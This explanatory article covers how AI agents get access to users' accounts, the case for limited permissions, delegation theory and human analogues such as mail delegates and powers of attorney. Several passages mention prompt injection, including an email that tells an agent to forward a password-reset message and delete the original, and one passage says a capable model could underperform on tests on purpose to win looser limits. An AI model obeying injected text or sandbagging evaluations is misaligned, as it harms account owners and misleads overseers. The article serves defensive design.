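# AI agents that act in a user's accounts: the access problem and limited permissions

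## What does an AI agent receive when it is let into an account?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions in software and choosing its own steps. Asked to buy a plane ticket, an agent can open the airline's website, fill in the passenger form and pay, where a chatbot would describe how to do it. Most agents run on a large language model, the sort of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Perplexity, best known for AI search, released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, on July 9, 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17. By December 2026, Google, Anthropic and Meta also had agents on the market. The companies suggest using agents for errands such as comparing utility plans, reserving restaurant tables, reconciling invoices and tidying an inbox.

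Almost all of those errands require access to somebody's account. Websites, apps, banks and shops mostly built their accounts for one person with full rights. Whoever signs in can read everything, change most of it and spend whatever the stored card allows. The access problem is that a user who wants an agent's help therefore often has to choose between giving it the whole account and giving it too little access to be useful.

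The access problem is older than AI. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, described it in July 2025, when people were first trying out ChatGPT agent. Askell had looked into hiring a personal assistant and noticed "how few of our existing structures support intermediate permissions". In Askell's account, either the assistant can act fully on the employer's behalf, and could defraud the employer, or the assistant can do nothing useful. Askell wondered whether AI agents would change that. An intermediate permission would let an agent do some useful things in an account but not everything the user could.

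Early users of ChatGPT agent found within an hour that giving it access was laborious and that the access it then had was broad. The agent worked in its own browser and began with no access to any accounts, so one tester had to remember passwords, type them in by hand and pass a two-factor check by phone. After that, the agent stayed logged in to LinkedIn, and opening a new tab was enough to get it into Google Calendar.

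### How an agent sees and acts

An agent works in a loop. Software around the model captures the state of the page and passes it to the model along with the user's request. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured command to click a certain button or type certain text. The software carries out the command, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts browsing agents by the form in which the model receives the page: its underlying code structure, annotated screenshots, or both. The paper tested seven agents on a mock website, where they had to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes.

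Anything a page shows can end up in the model's input. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and that anything visible there, including other people's private information, becomes part of the conversation. Text on a page can also steer the agent, which is how prompt injection attacks work.

Between the model's output and the click, the agent's maker can insert a check, such as whether the site is on the permitted list or whether the action needs the user's approval. Most of the limits that today's browser agents offer are checks of this kind, which aren't visible to the service.

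### Passwords, cookies and tokens

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which proves who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines what that requester may do. On an ordinary consumer website the two are almost the same, because the account has one owner, who may do anything in it.

A credential is anything that proves to a service who is calling. A password does this at sign-in. The service then opens a session so that the user doesn't have to retype the password on every page, and gives the browser a secret to send with each later request. This secret is usually a cookie, a short string that the browser stores and sends automatically. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats cookies as short-term session secrets, not as authenticators. The distinction matters because an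 ordinary session cookie works for any person or program that holds it. Newer designs tie the session to a cryptographic key, which makes a stolen cookie less useful.

NIST requires sessions to end after a set time and after a period of inactivity, partly in case the user has walked away. Any activity in the session restarts the inactivity clock, so an agent that keeps clicking will prevent the inactivity timeout even if the user has left.

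An access token is a credential that a service issues to a program. It can have an expiry time and a scope, which states the resources and operations it covers. NIST forbids services from treating a token, on its own, as a sign that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after the user has left. By contrast, a service that receives a session cookie usually presumes that the caller is the user.

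An agent can act in a user's account through impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the agent uses the user's own login, and the service cannot tell the agent from the user. In delegation, the agent acts under a grant that names both the agent and the user. A grant is the part of the user's authority that the agent has received, together with the conditions attached to it.

### Five routes of access

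The simplest way to let an agent into an account is through the browser the user already has open. Comet is a complete browser, Claude in Chrome is an extension, and Gemini in Chrome is part of Google's own browser. The agent gets no credential of its own and instead uses the cookies already in the browser. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent "has access to the same sites that you do", including signed-in ones. For an employee, as United Nations University pointed out about Comet, this access can include the company's single sign-on and administrator rights over its cloud services, and auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the employee. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a similar extension for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT desktop app offers an alternative, a built-in browser that, according to OpenAI, keeps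 its own state and does not use the Chrome profile.

A service cannot tell from the cookie whether it is dealing with the user or the agent, but it can look for other signs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to verify them. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome on a home or local connection. The survey found no documented way for the Comet browser to identify itself.

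An agent's behaviour is more revealing. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 trials from each of seven agents and compared them with 56 students doing the same tasks. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the agents, while a classifier that also looked at typing, scrolling and mouse movement caught all seven. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), the sign was more technical. Browser Use, an open-source agent, broke a rule about request headers in 89% of its requests. But these methods rely on agents being clumsy, and Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. Even when a service guesses correctly, it doesn't learn what the user has allowed the agent to do.

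On this route, the agent's maker enforces any limits the user sets. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the first, Claude asks before acting; in the second, an automatic check screens each action as Claude works; in the third, Claude skips both approvals and checks. Automatic screening is the default in the newer side panel. Users can allow a site once or permanently, and Anthropic bars some actions in every mode, including purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions. According to its safety page, however, users are responsible for any purchases Claude makes. Google's Gemini may ask the user to take over to make the final payment or accept terms, and Google says it aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form.

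Comet had looser limits at first, and the Index researchers never came across a request for approval. Perplexity later announced an update that aims to keep the assistant within permissions the user has approved, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports that users can also block the assistant on chosen sites or switch off its web actions. Perplexity lets company administrators control the assistant's access to specific domains.

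The user withdraws an agent's access by changing a setting in the extension or browser, without involving the service. The user and agent share one session at the service, so ending it there logs both out.

A cloud browser runs on the agent company's computers and keeps its own cookies. ChatGPT agent used one, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, that product is no longer available. OpenAI now directs its users to ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser has accepted logins since August 25, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses at the sign-in page, a separate model checks for signs of phishing, and the user types the password into a form that sends it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Google and Anthropic also keep passwords from their models by using password managers that fill in the login.

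None of this limits what the agent can do in the session that follows. The cookie is now stored on a computer at OpenAI, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that such a cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and could then use both logins from a Mac. The cloud browser does have the advantage of starting without any logins, so it can enter only the accounts where the user has signed it in, though it usually has the user's full rights in each of them.

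OpenAI's guide for website operators, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, explains that the browser also identifies itself by signing its requests cryptographically, under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. Sites can check the signature against a public key. ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 systems in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to sign its requests this way. The signature proves that a request comes from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show what the user has authorized. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) cautions that a plain script could also use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't prove that a language model chose the action.

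By default, ChatGPT asks the user before it opens a new site, and OpenAI designed it to ask again before a payment, a booking or any other action that is hard to reverse. Users can end a login by clearing that site's data in ChatGPT's settings. An agent can also change routes during a task. Google's Gemini Spark agent may switch from the user's own Chrome to a remote browser when the user shuts the laptop, and it then stops at any page that requires a login.

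A connector links the agent to a service through the service's programming interface instead of its web pages, usually with an access token that the user has approved through OAuth, the common standard for such consent. The service can then identify which program is calling, but not whether the user or the model chose a given action. TechSpot describes Comet's connector for mail and calendar as strictly opt-in, and users can revoke it in Perplexity's settings. The reviewer in Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* connected Spotify and OpenTable to Meta's consumer agent, reasoning that a bad playlist or a table at the wrong restaurant does little harm. The reviewer also suggested changing Muse's setting from "ask for some actions" to "always ask".

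OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app over the cloud browser when the app can do the job. How much less access the app gives the agent depends on the token's scope. OpenAI warned ChatGPT agent users that both connected apps and website logins could expose emails, files and account settings.

An agent with free use of the user's computer has the widest access. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own machine and can instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to its developers, it can execute any command on the operating system, read and write files, reach network services and, if WhatsApp is connected, message anyone. In the standard single-user setup, it runs commands without asking for approval, a default the developers call intentional.

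In such a case, it is hard to say exactly what the agent can access. OpenClaw's folder may hold WhatsApp credentials, Slack tokens and keys to AI models, and if the user lets it control a browser profile with open logins, the agent can enter those accounts as well. A service may recognise a bot by its token, but it will not recognise an agent that is using the user's browser session. Users can add a sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, a read-only mode or approval prompts. To withdraw access, they stop the program, and if secrets may have leaked, they must also replace each exposed credential. OpenClaw's own web interface has a similar access problem, since anyone with the shared password gets full operator rights, even if they request a narrower scope.

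The remaining option is to give the agent its own account. Engadget's reviewer had heard of people opening a Gmail address just for their agent, and OpenClaw's developers suggest a separate phone number for chat apps. The agent's credential then gives it no access to the user's data beyond what the user shares or forwards. The service treats the agent as another account holder, though it may not identify that holder as a program. This works well for services with sharing features, such as most calendars, but badly when the agent needs something held in the user's own account, such as airline miles.

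| Route | What the credential covers | Can the service tell agent from user? | How the user withdraws access | What the user can restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own browser (Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome) | Every site with an open login, usually with full rights | Not from the login; sometimes from behaviour | Agent or browser settings; ending the session at the service logs the user out too | Sites or web actions; approvals vary by product |
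| Cloud browser (ChatGPT Work) | Each site where the user signed it in, usually with full rights | Yes, if the site checks the signature | Clearing the site's data in ChatGPT | Sites; confirmation before consequential actions |
| Connector (Muse, Comet's mail and calendar link) | The token's scope, wide or narrow | Yes, as a program | Disconnecting in the agent's settings, often also at the service | Which services to connect; in Muse, how often it asks |
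| Run of the computer (OpenClaw) | Files, commands, stored tokens and any open logins within reach | Depends on the credential in use | Stopping the program; replacing any leaked credentials | Tools, folders, sandbox, command approval |
| Agent's own account | That account plus whatever the user shares | Yes, as another account holder | Ending the sharing or closing the account | Whatever the service's sharing settings allow |

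### What an intermediate permission can limit

A permission can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The most familiar limit is on the resource, such as a single calendar or folder of files. A permission can also allow reading but not writing, and write access itself varies, since adding an event to a calendar is a smaller power than deleting one. When an agent sends an email or a payment out of the account, the recipient matters, and for payments so does the amount. A limit on each purchase is not enough, because an agent that buys the same thing twice may stay under it both times.

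Duration ranges from a single action, as with the "Allow this time only" button in Claude's side panel, to a login that lasts until it expires. Approval determines whether the agent can act immediately or must wait for the user to approve the specific action. Revocability is how quickly the user can withdraw the grant, and whether doing so disrupts anything else. Revoking access does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email from the user's mailbox.

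The browser agents mostly offer two of these, resource and approval, and for them the resource is a whole website. A user who permits a webmail site therefore permits reading, sending and deleting mail, unless the agent's maker has added a rule against it. Approval can partly make up for such broad permission, but it interrupts the user.

### A flight under $400

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for under $400, put it in the calendar, and email the itinerary to one colleague. The user lets the agent into the airline, calendar and mail accounts through ordinary logins, and the airline account stores a payment card.

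| | What the task needs | What the full logins give |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | One new booking, one calendar event, one outgoing email | All trips and stored traveller details, the whole calendar, the whole mailbox |
| Read or write | Reading fares and free times; adding a booking and an event; sending one message | Reading, changing and deleting, often including account settings |
| Recipient | One airline for the money, one colleague for the itinerary | Anyone with an email address; whatever the airline's site sells |
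| Amount | One payment under $400 | Repeated payments, up to the card's limit |
| Duration | Until the itinerary has gone out | Until the sessions expire or someone ends them |
| Approval | A yes to the chosen flight before payment | Only what the agent's maker or the bank happens to require |
| Revocability | Ending the agent's access alone | In the user's own browser, ending the session for both |

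The gap between what the task requires and what the agent receives is widest for the mailbox. The agent needs to send only one message, but a full mail login also lets it read password-reset codes from other services, which can open accounts unrelated to the trip. A narrower permission is awkward to specify because, if the airline emails the itinerary, the agent has to read a message that doesn't exist yet when the user grants the permission.

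The products would handle the payment differently. Under Anthropic's published rules, Claude in Chrome would have to stop before buying the ticket. Gemini in Chrome may hand the last step to the user, and ChatGPT Work should ask for confirmation in the chat. In each case, the airline's website receives an ordinary order. The $400 limit exists only in the user's instructions to the model, so if the user confirms a $430 ticket without looking closely, nothing on the airline's side will stop the purchase.

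## Why are full access and no access both poor choices?

In the flight example, the full logins give the agent far more access than the errand needs. Security engineers have had a rule against this since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege means that a program or user should hold only the permissions its task needs. Their main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission.

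Saltzer and Schroeder's opening example was also an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list. The airline might withhold that list from reservation clerks so that a manager reviews any police request for it. Saltzer and Schroeder contrasted this controlled sharing with "all-or-nothing" systems, which could only isolate users from one another or share material with everyone. Most early commercial time-sharing services were all-or-nothing, and people who use agents still face a similar choice with most consumer accounts.

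Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a design that breaks one of their principles deserves a careful look but may still be acceptable. Whether a limited grant is worth having therefore depends on its drawbacks and on what it prevents.

### The flight in numbers

The figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose that with full logins the errand saves the user $15 worth of time, but misuse would cost $20,000 because the mailbox leads to other accounts. A limited grant allows one payment under $400, one new calendar event and one message to the colleague. The errand is then worth $13, because the agent can't look through old trips for the user's preferences, and setting up the grant takes $2 worth of the user's time. Misuse of the limited grant would cost $400. An agent with no access provides no value, though it also creates no risk of misuse.

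Let q be the chance of misuse during the task, whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake causes it. The expected values are:

- Full logins: 15 − 20,000q
- Limited grant: 13 − 2 − 400q = 11 − 400q
- No access: 0

The limited grant beats full logins when 11 − 400q is greater than 15 − 20,000q. Rearranging gives 19,600q > 4, so q must be above about 0.02%, or one task in 4,900. The limited grant beats no access when 400q is less than 11, so q must be below 2.75%, or about one task in 36. Between those bounds, the limited grant is the best choice.

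| Chance of misuse per task | Full logins | Limited grant | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $13.00 | $10.96 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$5.00 | $10.60 | $0 |
| 1 in 100 | −$185.00 | $7.00 | $0 |
| 1 in 20 | −$985.00 | −$9.00 | $0 |

A user who can choose only between full access and no access should hand over the logins when the risk q is below 0.075% (15 divided by 20,000) and otherwise book the flight personally. If q is one in 1,000, that user books the flight personally and misses out on the $10.60 that a limited grant would have been worth.

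The lower bound is the extra value of full access, $4, divided by the extra loss it risks, $19,600. A larger possible loss lowers this bound. If misuse of the full logins could cost $200,000, the limited grant would become the better choice once the chance of misuse reached about one in 50,000. The upper bound is the net value of the limited grant divided by its own possible loss. A more expensive set-up raises the lower bound and reduces the upper one.

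The range exists only if the limited grant keeps a larger share of the value of full access than of its possible loss. Here the limited grant does well because it keeps 73% of the value (11 out of 15) but only 2% of the loss. A limit that removed half the value and half the loss would never be strictly the best choice.

The calculation leaves out a few things, most of which favour the limited grant. It assumes the user is neutral about risk, but someone who couldn't afford to lose $20,000 should switch to the limited grant at a lower q. It also uses the same q for both grants, although an agent with limited access can't follow malicious messages in the parts of the mailbox it can't open. Finally, it omits losses to other people, such as a colleague whose emails the agent leaks. The user may not have considered that harm when choosing how much access to give.

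### How much freedom should the agent have?

Economists have studied a more general version of this choice since the 1970s. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises the founding model, which Bengt Holmström developed in a 1978 thesis and a 1984 paper. The person who delegates, called the principal, decides which of the possible actions, A, to permit. The permitted actions form the delegation set. The agent then learns a fact, θ, that the principal can't observe, and picks its favourite permitted action, a. The principal receives a payoff v(a, θ) and the agent receives u(a, θ).

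A wider set of permitted choices lets the agent make better use of what it knows, but also gives it more room to follow its own preferences. Holmström identified when the best set is a single interval, such as every price up to a ceiling, and showed that the agent should get more discretion as its preferences move closer to the principal's. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek described the best set in more detail and confirmed that an interval is optimal when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

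Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the theory to AI agents, where a cap can represent a limit on spending, tool use or authorisation. To put their simplest case in invented dollar figures, suppose the right price for a trip is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, the agent always prefers a ticket $200 more expensive than the right one, and the harm grows with the square of the error. The agent overspends by $200 on cheap trips whatever the cap, but the cap restrains it on expensive trips, sometimes so much that it buys a worse ticket than the user needs.

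The best cap balances those errors, so it equals the average right price for the trips where it binds. A cap of $800 meets this condition because it binds whenever the right price is above $600, and the average of the prices between $600 and $1,000 is $800. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a bias of b, the best cap is 1 − b if b is at most one half.

This assumes that the user knows the agent's bias, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls unrealistic for AI. Bergemann and colleagues replace the known bias with a range of possible ones, with mean b̄ and variance σ². The best cap is then 1 − √(b̄² + σ²), as long as none of the possible biases exceeds the cap. Uncertainty therefore lowers the best cap even when the average bias stays the same. For example, if the user thinks the agent's bias is equally likely to be $0 or $400,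 the average is still $200, but the best cap falls from $800 to about $717.

Some other assumptions of the theory fit an AI agent well. The agent often knows more than the user, since it has read fares that the user hasn't. The classic models also rule out payments that depend on the outcome, just as a user can't offer an agent a bonus or dock its wages and can only permit or forbid actions.

The theory's assumption that an agent has settled preferences of its own fits AI agents less well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (*Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026) think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that an agent can still pursue a goal its designers specified badly. Prompt injection is a harder case for the theory, because an agent that was serving the user may start serving whoever wrote the page it is reading.

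*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) comes closer to that situation. In its model, an AI that advises on medical treatment is either wholly helpful or wholly hostile, and the designer doesn't know which. Giving the AI more patient data increases both the good a helpful one can do and the harm a hostile one can do. The designer can limit the harm by restricting how many patients the advice can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be mistreated.

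However, a middle option is not always best in their results. When the designer already has a fairly good idea of whether each group needs treatment, the best case improves and the worst case deteriorates at a constant rate as trust increases. A designer who gives the two cases fixed weights can then do no better than one of the extremes. A middle option stands out only for groups whose chance of needing treatment is closer to even. The flight example resembles this second situation, because the first small grant of access provides most of the value at very little risk.

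The theory also assumes that the agent can't act outside the permitted set. A $400 limit that exists only in the user's instructions to the model doesn't meet that condition. A user can permit an interval of prices, but reading, sending and deleting mail don't form an interval, so the user has to decide on each of those permissions separately.

### Email as the key to other accounts

One objection to limited grants is that some of them allow more than they appear to. Email is the clearest case, because password-reset messages for other accounts arrive in the mailbox. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes how an attacker could request a password reset in the victim's name, then email the victim's agent and ask it to forward the reset message and delete the original. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI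 agent access*, Rishi Bhargava puts email first among the things to be careful with and warns that an agent with inbox access could reset banking and shopping passwords. Bhargava has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of Descope, an identity security company, but inbox access does make such resets possible.

In the flight example, permission to "only read" the mailbox could expose the user to nearly as large a loss as the full logins. Once the possible loss passes about $14,700, which is 73% of $20,000, the limited grant is not the best choice at any value of q, and the user has spent $2 for very little protection.

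This is a good argument against badly designed permissions, and it shows that a permission's label doesn't reliably indicate its risk. An attacker can't use a reset link that stays in the mailbox, but the link becomes dangerous if the agent can also send messages or browse the web. An agent with read-only mail access and an unrestricted browser could request a reset, read the link and use it without sending anything, so the two permissions have to be judged together.

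*Agentic Email* describes a person who gives an agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies to a plain text file, where formatting can't hide instructions, and the person reviews them. According to the essay, this setup is far less capable than full access. For a flight booking, a narrower rule could let the agent read only the airline's messages and write only to the colleague. The agent would then never see the bank's reset messages, but it would still see the airline's unless the rule excluded those too.

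### Errands that cross several services

Another objection is that an agent limited to one part of one account can't do much. The flight involves three services, and more ambitious tasks would involve more.

Herrmann and colleagues show why broad access is valuable, using the word "reach" for the range of problems an agent can access. In one example, Alice can open three boxes, each with a mixture of gains and losses. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but can also open two boxes that contain only gains. Alice should delegate to Bob purely because of those extra boxes. But they add that reach can also make things much worse if it gives the agent access to much worse options.

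A full login adds both good and bad options, while a limited grant can add mostly good ones. The flight errand needs very little from each service, so the number of services alone doesn't justify full access. More services do make limits more expensive to set up. If setting limits cost the user $2 for each of the three services, the limited grant would be best only when q was between about 0.04% and 1.75%. With seven services, the set-up would cost $14, more than the $13 the errand was worth.

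### The cost of managing permissions

Managing an agent's access takes attention, even within one service. Tomašev and colleagues draw on transaction cost economics, which counts negotiating and monitoring as part of the cost of delegating. They suggest that for high-consequence tasks this overhead could make a human the cheaper choice. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will make errors if they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different specification language. A single error in a permission could turn a $400 risk into a $20,000 one. Frequent approval requests also wear users down until they stop reading them.

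But a user doesn't have to write a new grant for every task. If one grant serves 20 trips, the set-up costs 10 cents a trip, and the grant is the best choice over a wider range, from about 0.01% to 3.2%. The user can also save attention for actions that are hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues would put stricter limits on sending an external email or executing a trade than on drafting an email. By the same reasoning, an agent could add calendar events freely but not make payments.

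For a one-off errand in an unimportant account, the objection mostly stands. When the worst outcome is a bad playlist, it makes sense to grant full access rather than spend time on settings.

### Would better models make limits unnecessary?

In the flight example, full access is the best choice once q falls below 0.02%, because the limited grant's lost usefulness and set-up then outweigh the expected losses it prevents. Delegation theory also supports giving better-aligned agents more freedom.

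It is hard to know when q has fallen that far. To be 95% confident that misuse happens in fewer than one task in 4,900, a tester would need to see about 14,700 independent tasks in a row without misuse, which an AI company could collect but an individual user could not. Even a long clean record is limited evidence of safety against attackers, because they change their methods. Measured attack rates give the chance that an attack succeeds, but q also depends on how often the agent encounters one. As agents improve, users are likely to trust them with larger sums, so q would have to fall further before full access makes sense.

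A newer agent can also have a smaller average bias but a larger worst-case bias. The agent discussed earlier overspends by a known $200 and should have a cap of $800. If the user replaces it with a newer model that has a three-in-four chance of no bias and a one-in-four chance of a $400 bias, the expected bias halves to $100, but the formula of Bergemann and colleagues still gives a cap of $800.

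They also consider setting each model's cap based on its test results. This works well if more capable models are less biased, because a weaker, more biased model can't fake a high score to get a looser cap. If more capable models are more biased, a strong model could underperform on purpose to get the looser cap meant for weaker ones. Testing then doesn't help, and the designer does best by giving every model the same cap. More capable models therefore get wider permissions only if their alignment improves along with their abilities.

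Herrmann and colleagues similarly find that delegating a particular kind of task to an agent can be rational despite considerable misalignment, if the agent is well informed enough or has enough reach. Being willing to delegate every decision, however, requires near-perfect alignment, even in a model where both sides reason ideally. Giving an agent a full login comes close to delegating every decision, at least for everything the account can do.

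The case for limits that hold whatever the model does is therefore strongest where the possible loss is large, but the limits can still change. A user might reasonably raise the flight cap from $400 to $1,000 as the agent's record improves, particularly if the old cap keeps ruling out suitable tickets. But booking a flight never requires the bank's password-reset messages, so if the mail service can withhold them at no extra effort to the user, withholding them is worthwhile however small q becomes.

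## How do people give a human assistant limited authority?

In many offices, an assistant can answer an executive's mail through a separate login with fewer rights, without knowing the executive's password. A company card can have a limit on each purchase, and a power of attorney can cover only the sale of one house. These are limited grants, like the one in the flight example. They work partly through settings and partly through law and the fear of getting caught, but only the settings apply to software in the same way.

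### Mail and calendars

Google and Microsoft both use the word "delegate" for a person who uses their own login to work in someone else's mailbox. Gmail has a single level of delegation. Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email* says a delegate can read, send and delete messages but can't chat for the owner or change the Gmail password. Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online* describes separate permissions for reading and sending in Exchange, Microsoft's mail system for organisations. Microsoft's *About delegates* lists three further permission levels for individual folders and calendars.

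| Permission | What the delegate can do | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail delegate | Read, send and delete mail | Chatting for the owner; changing the password |
| Exchange Full Access | Open the mailbox; view, add and remove its contents | Sending from the mailbox |
| Exchange Send As | Send mail that appears to come straight from the owner | Reading the mailbox |
| Exchange Send on Behalf | Send mail that names both delegate and owner | Reading the mailbox |
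| Outlook Reviewer | Read items in a folder or calendar | Creating or changing anything |
| Outlook Author | Read and create items; change and delete their own | Changing the owner's items |
| Outlook Editor | Read, create, change and delete all items | Deciding who else has access |

A message sent with Exchange's Send As permission doesn't show that a delegate wrote it, but the "From" line of a message sent with Send on Behalf names both the delegate and the owner. If a delegate has both permissions, Exchange always uses Send As, so an owner who wants recipients to know who wrote a message should grant only Send on Behalf.

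For the flight errand, Send on Behalf would let an assistant email the itinerary without being able to read any of the owner's mail. The assistant could still email people other than the one colleague, because none of these permissions limits the recipient. Gmail's version is a poor fit because it gives the assistant access to the whole mailbox, including password-reset messages from other services.

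An assistant's access also depends on default settings. Drexel LeBow's *Allowing colleague manage your email and calendar* notes that a new Outlook delegate can at first read only the meeting requests and responses in the inbox. The default for calendars is broader. University of Vermont's *Permission levels and recommendations* gives Editor as the standard level for a delegate, though Author would be enough to add a flight.

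Most of these controls are available only through organisations. Outlook's delegate access requires a work or school account, and only an administrator can grant Send As. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Manage Full Mailbox, Send As, and Send on Behalf of Permissions*, the permissions work only between the university's own accounts, so a professor there couldn't grant them to an outside assistant with a Gmail address. Individuals can also delegate access in Gmail, but only at its one broad level.

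### Cards, bank mandates and powers of attorney

An additional card lets a helper spend money without the owner's login. Employers can often set a company card to refuse purchases above a certain amount or from certain kinds of merchant. A spending limit reduces the owner's possible loss, but P&N Bank's *Account access options explained* says the primary account holder is responsible for everything an additional cardholder buys. It suggests setting limits and reading statements regularly.

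Some banks also let a customer authorise another person to operate the account, which British banks call a third-party mandate. In Australia, CommBank's *What is third-party access?* says the owner can withdraw access at any time through online banking, which also cuts off any linked cards. Access also ends if the owner dies or loses the capacity to make financial decisions. This arrangement suits someone with a broken leg better than someone with advancing dementia, whose helper would lose access when help was needed most.

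A power of attorney is a signed document that authorises one person to act for another. A limited power covers a stated act or period, while a general one covers most or all of the person's financial affairs. An enduring power, which Americans call durable, continues after the person loses capacity. *Account access and authorities*, from BCU, another Australian bank, says that a power of attorney has strong legal safeguards, including the attorney's duty to act in the person's best interests, and that an ordinary account authority has weaker ones.

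The limits in a power of attorney are written for people to read, so they depend on the bank's staff noticing them. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The reasonable steps* includes the kinds of limit a power of attorney can contain, and their effect, among the matters banks should understand. An online banking system may have no setting for these limits.

In *Designing Behavioural Nudges to Encourage Financial Propriety of Older Adult Proxies*, a thesis on online banking in Canada, Havens (2024) points out that a power of attorney doesn't itself give access to an account. The attorney has to use whatever access the bank provides. A joint account makes the helper a full and equal owner, and a trustee account takes away the older person's own access. Someone authorized only to pay the electricity bill could therefore get a login that can empty the account. The $400 limit in an AI agent's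 instructions has the same weakness, because it doesn't restrict what the login can do.

### When an assistant goes beyond the limits

The law of agency uses the same terms for people, calling an office assistant an agent and the employer the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, sets out the US common law of agency. It doesn't bind courts, but they often rely on it.

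An assistant has actual authority for an act if the assistant reasonably believes, from what the employer has said or done, that the employer wants it done. An assistant has apparent authority if an outsider dealing with the assistant reasonably believes the assistant has authority, and that belief can be traced to something the employer said or did.

An employer can therefore owe money for a purchase they never allowed. Suppose Dana tells a travel agency that Lee, her assistant, books her flights, and for two years Dana pays the invoices without complaint. Dana then privately tells Lee not to spend more than $400 without asking, but Lee books a $900 ticket. Lee had no actual authority to buy it, but the agency reasonably believed otherwise, so Dana has to pay. She can try to recover the loss from Lee, who had a duty to follow her instruction. If Dana had told the agency about the $400 limit,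 it could not reasonably have relied on Lee's word for a $900 ticket.

Suppose Lee had instead used a travel agency that had never dealt with Dana. Dana would probably owe nothing at first, because Dana had done nothing to make that agency trust Lee. But if Dana learned the price and took the flight anyway, Dana would ratify the booking. Ratification gives an unauthorised act the same effect as if the employer had authorised it beforehand.

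Withdrawing authority can also require more than telling the assistant. If Dana dismisses Lee, Lee's actual authority ends, but the first travel agency may still reasonably believe that Lee books Dana's flights, so Dana needs to tell the agency as well.

The duty of loyalty covers choices that a spending limit leaves open. An assistant must act for the employer's benefit in everything connected with the job. If Lee books a $390 ticket to get a voucher from the airline, when a $250 ticket would serve Dana just as well, Lee has breached this duty even though the purchase is within the limit. In the delegation models discussed earlier, the principal could respond to an agent's bias only by narrowing the permitted choices. An employer can give a human assistant more discretion, partly because the law forbids the assistant to use it for personal gain.

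### Checks, insurance and punishment

An employer has to discover a loss before making a legal claim over it. Bank statements and audits can reveal the loss, and alerts can reveal it sooner. In the *National Age-Friendly Banking Survey* (2026) by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, 60.3% of adults used alerts about suspicious account activity, and 38.1% used printed statements. The Australian Law Reform Commission quotes a list of warning signs that includes unusual cash-machine withdrawals, activity in a previously inactive account and the addition of a joint owner.

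Two-person approval can stop a theft before the money leaves. One employee prepares a payment and another releases it, so a thief needs an accomplice, a forged approval or a colleague who doesn't look closely. Because it takes a second person's time, companies tend to keep it for large payments.

Employers can also insure against dishonest staff with a fidelity bond, which reimburses them if an employee steals. US law requires most people who handle pension-plan money to have such a bond, generally for at least 10% of the amount they handle, up to a cap. The bond spreads the loss but doesn't prevent theft, so employers rely partly on the fear of dismissal, a bad reference or prison to deter it.

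Limits on an assistant's authority don't always work. Joyti De-Laurey, a personal assistant at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in London, handled private errands and paperwork for the bankers she worked for. She forged their signatures and took more than £4 million from three of them. One noticed money was missing when he checked an account before making a donation. De-Laurey claimed the money was a reward for her services, but a jury convicted her in 2004 and she was sentenced to seven years in prison. Requiring a signature was meant to leave the final decision with her employers, but once she could forge it, they depended on somebody reading the statements to catch the theft.

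### Where people share passwords instead

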